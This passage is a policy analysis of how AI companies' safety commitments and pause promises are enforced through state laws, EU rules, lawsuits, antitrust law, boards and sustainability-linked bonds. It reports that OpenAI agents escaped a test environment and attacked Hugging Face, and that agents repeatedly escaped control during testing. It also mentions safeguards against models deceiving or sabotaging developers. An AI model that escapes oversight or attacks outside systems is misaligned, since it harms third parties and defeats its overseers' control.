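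In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A company that had reached a limit on perplexity could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, which can make it better at proving theorems or writing software without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan expects the limit to push companies in that direction. Moving a military payday to meet a deficit target similarly satisfied a rule without reducing total spending.

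Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game. Larsen and colleagues illustrate this with an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be very bad at predicting ordinary text, while its other abilities hardly suffer. If one letter in 1,000 is a Z, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ each time, its average surprise rises by one bit per letter. An inspector would spot such a crude trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing development, and would use it only alongside them.

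## What enforces a company's published commitment

Every promise in a company's safety policy, including any limit on perplexity, needs somebody to act when the company breaks it. A regulator, an investor or a director can act only after finding out about the breach, and the penalty has to exceed what the company gained from it. But none of them can do much if the company was free to rewrite the promise the day before it applied.

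### Laws that bind a company to its own framework

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

Although some of the law's other duties, such as reporting serious incidents, also apply to smaller developers, the framework requirement and these penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A single penalty is therefore always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Suppose a company would gain $200 million by launching a model on schedule instead of waiting a month for a safeguard that its framework requires. Even if the company is certain to be caught, the penalties deter it only if a court counts at least 200 violations.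 An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so 20 violations would have been enough.

The company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, and the law sets no standard for the justification. On this wording, a company could drop a requirement on Monday, launch on Tuesday and publish the change a month later. But leaving the old framework on its website in the meantime might break the law's separate ban on misleading statements.

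New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states. The Illinois penalties (Latham & Watkins, 2026) are the same as New York's.

| Law | When companies must follow their own framework | Who can penalize a breach | Largest penalty |
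|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger |

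Illinois differs from the other two states in how anyone would discover a breach. Developers there will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier draft of California's bill also required yearly audits, starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). California's attorney general therefore depends mostly on what companies publish, what employees report and what goes visibly wrong. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to keep the full text for five years.

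The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, follow it, and send the Commission's AI Office the full text of any change within five business days. The code also comes closer than any of the state laws to requiring a pause, because signatories agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if its risks are acceptable under their own criteria, set beforehand. The Commission, however, can object that a framework is too weak to satisfy the Act, a power that SB 53 gives no official in California.

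For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine is $300 million. That would be enough to deter the early launch in the example if the Commission were likely to discover the breach and impose the full amount. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat any developer that signed the European code as compliant with the state's rules. The enacted law lets developers follow other rules in place of California's only for incident reporting, and those rules must be federal.

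### Why Anthropic has two documents

All three state laws leave the content of the framework largely to the company. A company can therefore avoid the legal risk of promising to pause by promising only to "consider appropriate measures". Cukierman and colleagues found a version of this problem with exchange rates, where a heavier penalty for breaking a promise makes people less willing to give one.

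In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it. If the two documents are legally separate, Anthropic can be fined for breaking the compliance framework but not for breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the commitments to delay.

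A court might not accept that the Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from the framework the law requires. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the policy quite well. The law also bans a developer from making false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. Anthropic could therefore be liable for falsely claiming to have followed the voluntary policy, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

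### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

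OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it relied on substitutes because it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not think the wording was ambiguous.

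The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If the case ever reached a court, much would depend on whose reading of unclear wording the court accepted. Courts usually read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. Reading safety frameworks the same way would give companies a reason to write them clearly, while deferring to the company's own reading would let it use vague wording as an unannounced **escape clause**.

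### False promises to the public

Consumer-protection law can apply to statements that a company never put in a framework. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and spent two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. Under this theory, breaking an internal rule can make a public assurance misleading even if no law required the rule.

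OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total could be trivial or enormous, depending on how violations are counted. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count a misleading statement once for each time the company made it. In 2022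 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at only $1,250 per violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct, which would remove the **temptation**, however large.

Detection has been harder. California says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The attorney general's office then spent months asking for details of other incidents and says it received mostly blog posts, public information and redacted letters. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office still doesn't know the full extent of the problem. A rival deciding whether to keep its side of a pause has little chance of finding out what happened inside a company if a state with subpoena powers cannot easily do so.

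Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026).

A company can break some promises legally. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or if it implies something false about what the company is doing now. A company that sincerely promises to pause, changes its mind and says so has usually deceived nobody. The exception is when people have already given something up in reliance on the promise. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data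 it had collected under the old ones. An employee who joined an AI company because of its promise to pause has also relied on that promise, but would find it harder to say what the company took.

Federal penalties for deception also tend to arrive late, because the FTC usually has to obtain an order against a company and can collect large penalties only if the company then breaks it. Facebook settled charges of breaking its privacy promises in 2011 without a fine, and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating the settlement. OpenAI is already in a similar position on one point, because it signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general when it restructured in 2025. The agreement required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).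 OpenAI can rewrite its published framework on its own, but it needs the attorney general's consent to change this agreement.

Private groups can also sue under California's unfair competition law if they can show that they themselves lost money or property. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asks a court to stop conduct that it describes as endangering the public. Much of its evidence is the companies' own warnings, including a statement in Anthropic's amended filing to investors that a catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

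### What investors can sue for

Anthropic has good reason to put such warnings in a filing. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Congress gave companies some protection for predictions that come with proper warnings, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Disclosing the risks frankly is therefore a company's best defence against shareholder lawsuits, even if the disclosure helps other plaintiffs.

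Courts are less strict about general statements of principle. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned for violating an ethics code that the company had promoted. A federal appeals court threw out the case in 2017, ruling that such codes are aspirational and don't guarantee that everyone will obey them. Statements of fact about safety are riskier. The Brazilian mining company Vale told investors that its dams met strict standards before one collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. US regulators accused Vale of obtaining false stability certificates, and the company paid $55.9 million to settle. A pledge such as "We aim to pause if our safeguards fall short" is an aspiration, like the ethics code. A company that writes "our safeguards met the standard in our policy" is making a factual claim like Vale's.

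Investors also have little incentive to enforce a pause commitment, because they sue when the share price falls. If a company secretly breaks its promise and launches early, its share price may rise, and shareholders then have no loss to recover until something goes badly wrong.

### Pledges without a penalty

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the accord has four layers:

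- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The second and third layers would help people inside the company detect a breach. But Business Standard points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and it contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord may still have some legal effect, because a company that publicly and falsely claims to have the four layers is making the kind of statement that consumer-protection law covers.

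Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

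The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Some high scores are also uninformative. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them received credit without making any models that produce either. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour. Every company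 reported what its models could do, as Wang and colleagues note, but companies would have wanted to tell customers this even without a pledge.

The result is still discouraging for pause commitments. These companies had made their promises publicly to the White House, and most of the promises were far easier to keep than a promise to stop a training run would be, yet outsiders could confirm only about half of the promised compliance.

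### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Companies might keep to a pause more reliably if they signed a contract with each other, but competition law may forbid that. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the leading US labs slow down together. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed on social media, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

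The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when competitors agree to produce less. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can claim three times their losses. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court answered that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not argue that competition was dangerous.

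The government has also challenged an agreement to slow down a technology. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. An exemption for slowdowns therefore needs care, because competitors may also agree to delay something that would benefit the public.

A company can face antitrust risk for publishing a commitment that depends on what its competitors do, even if it signs no contract with them. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, told investors on a conference call that the company would stop undercutting its only rival, but would resume the price war if the rival kept going after its customers. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had agreed to nothing. "We will pause if our competitors do" has the same form. A court would probably treat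 a safety commitment differently from one about coupon prices, but a company's lawyers cannot be sure of that.

Companies can reduce this antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would object to a plan, although its answer does not stop customers from suing. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims, as the government did for medical supplies during the pandemic. Agreements on how to test models carry much less antitrust risk than agreements on when to release them. Under the White House accord, the companies meet regularly to develop safety standards, but the accord isn't a statute and cannot exempt them from antitrust law. A general exemption for joint pauses would need an act of Congress.

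### Directors, trustees and staff

People inside a company can find out about a breach sooner than any regulator. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it matters who chooses the board. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, while a single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to abandon a pause or to keep one. The trustees could replace directors who ignored the policy, but the terms of the trust can also change.

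Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to do so.

A board with formal power over a company may be unable to enforce a decision that staff and investors reject. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal authority, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A board that ordered an unpopular pause would face the same threat, although these directors had not been trying to enforce one.

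Employees can also help enforce a commitment by reporting a breach. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and share the reports every quarter with all directors except those accused of wrongdoing in them. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The protection doesn't cover contractors, whom the legislature removed from the bill, or employees whose only complaint is that the company broke a voluntary promise.

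Outside evaluators who work with a company's internal data have some of the access that staff have, and more independence. Anthropic gave METR such data to assess how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its conclusion in November 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still contradict the company in public, and it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR had no power to delay anything, and neither did the outside testers who told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

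### A promise with a price attached

Some companies make promises that carry an automatic penalty. A sustainability-linked bond pays investors a higher interest rate if the borrower misses a stated environmental target. The Italian power company Enel sold the first one in 2019 and later issued many more. Some of them required Enel to emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2023. It emitted 160, partly because the Italian government had wanted more coal power during the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

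The interest rate on those bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points. Nobody had to sue or decide whether the coal was a good excuse. Enel could not change the target on its own, because the target was part of its contract with the bondholders.

The penalty was small, though. On €1 billion of bonds, a quarter of a percentage point is €2.5 million a year. Even on €10 billion it would be €25 million, or about 0.4 percent of the €6.5 billion in ordinary profit that Enel reported for 2023. Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon found in *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022) that the lower interest rate investors accepted on such bonds often saved companies more than they could lose by missing the target. For example, a company that borrows €1 billion for ten years at 0.05 percentage points below its usual rate saves €5 million over the life of the bond. If the target date falls at the end of the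 eighth year and the company misses the target, it pays an extra €5 million over the last two years, so it breaks even without having tried to keep its promise.

An AI company could borrow on similar terms, with an interest rate that rises if it trains a new model before an independent auditor has certified its security. If it had $10 billion of such debt, a rise of 0.25 percentage points would cost it $25 million a year. The rate would have to rise by 2 percentage points to cancel the $200 million gain from the early launch within a year.
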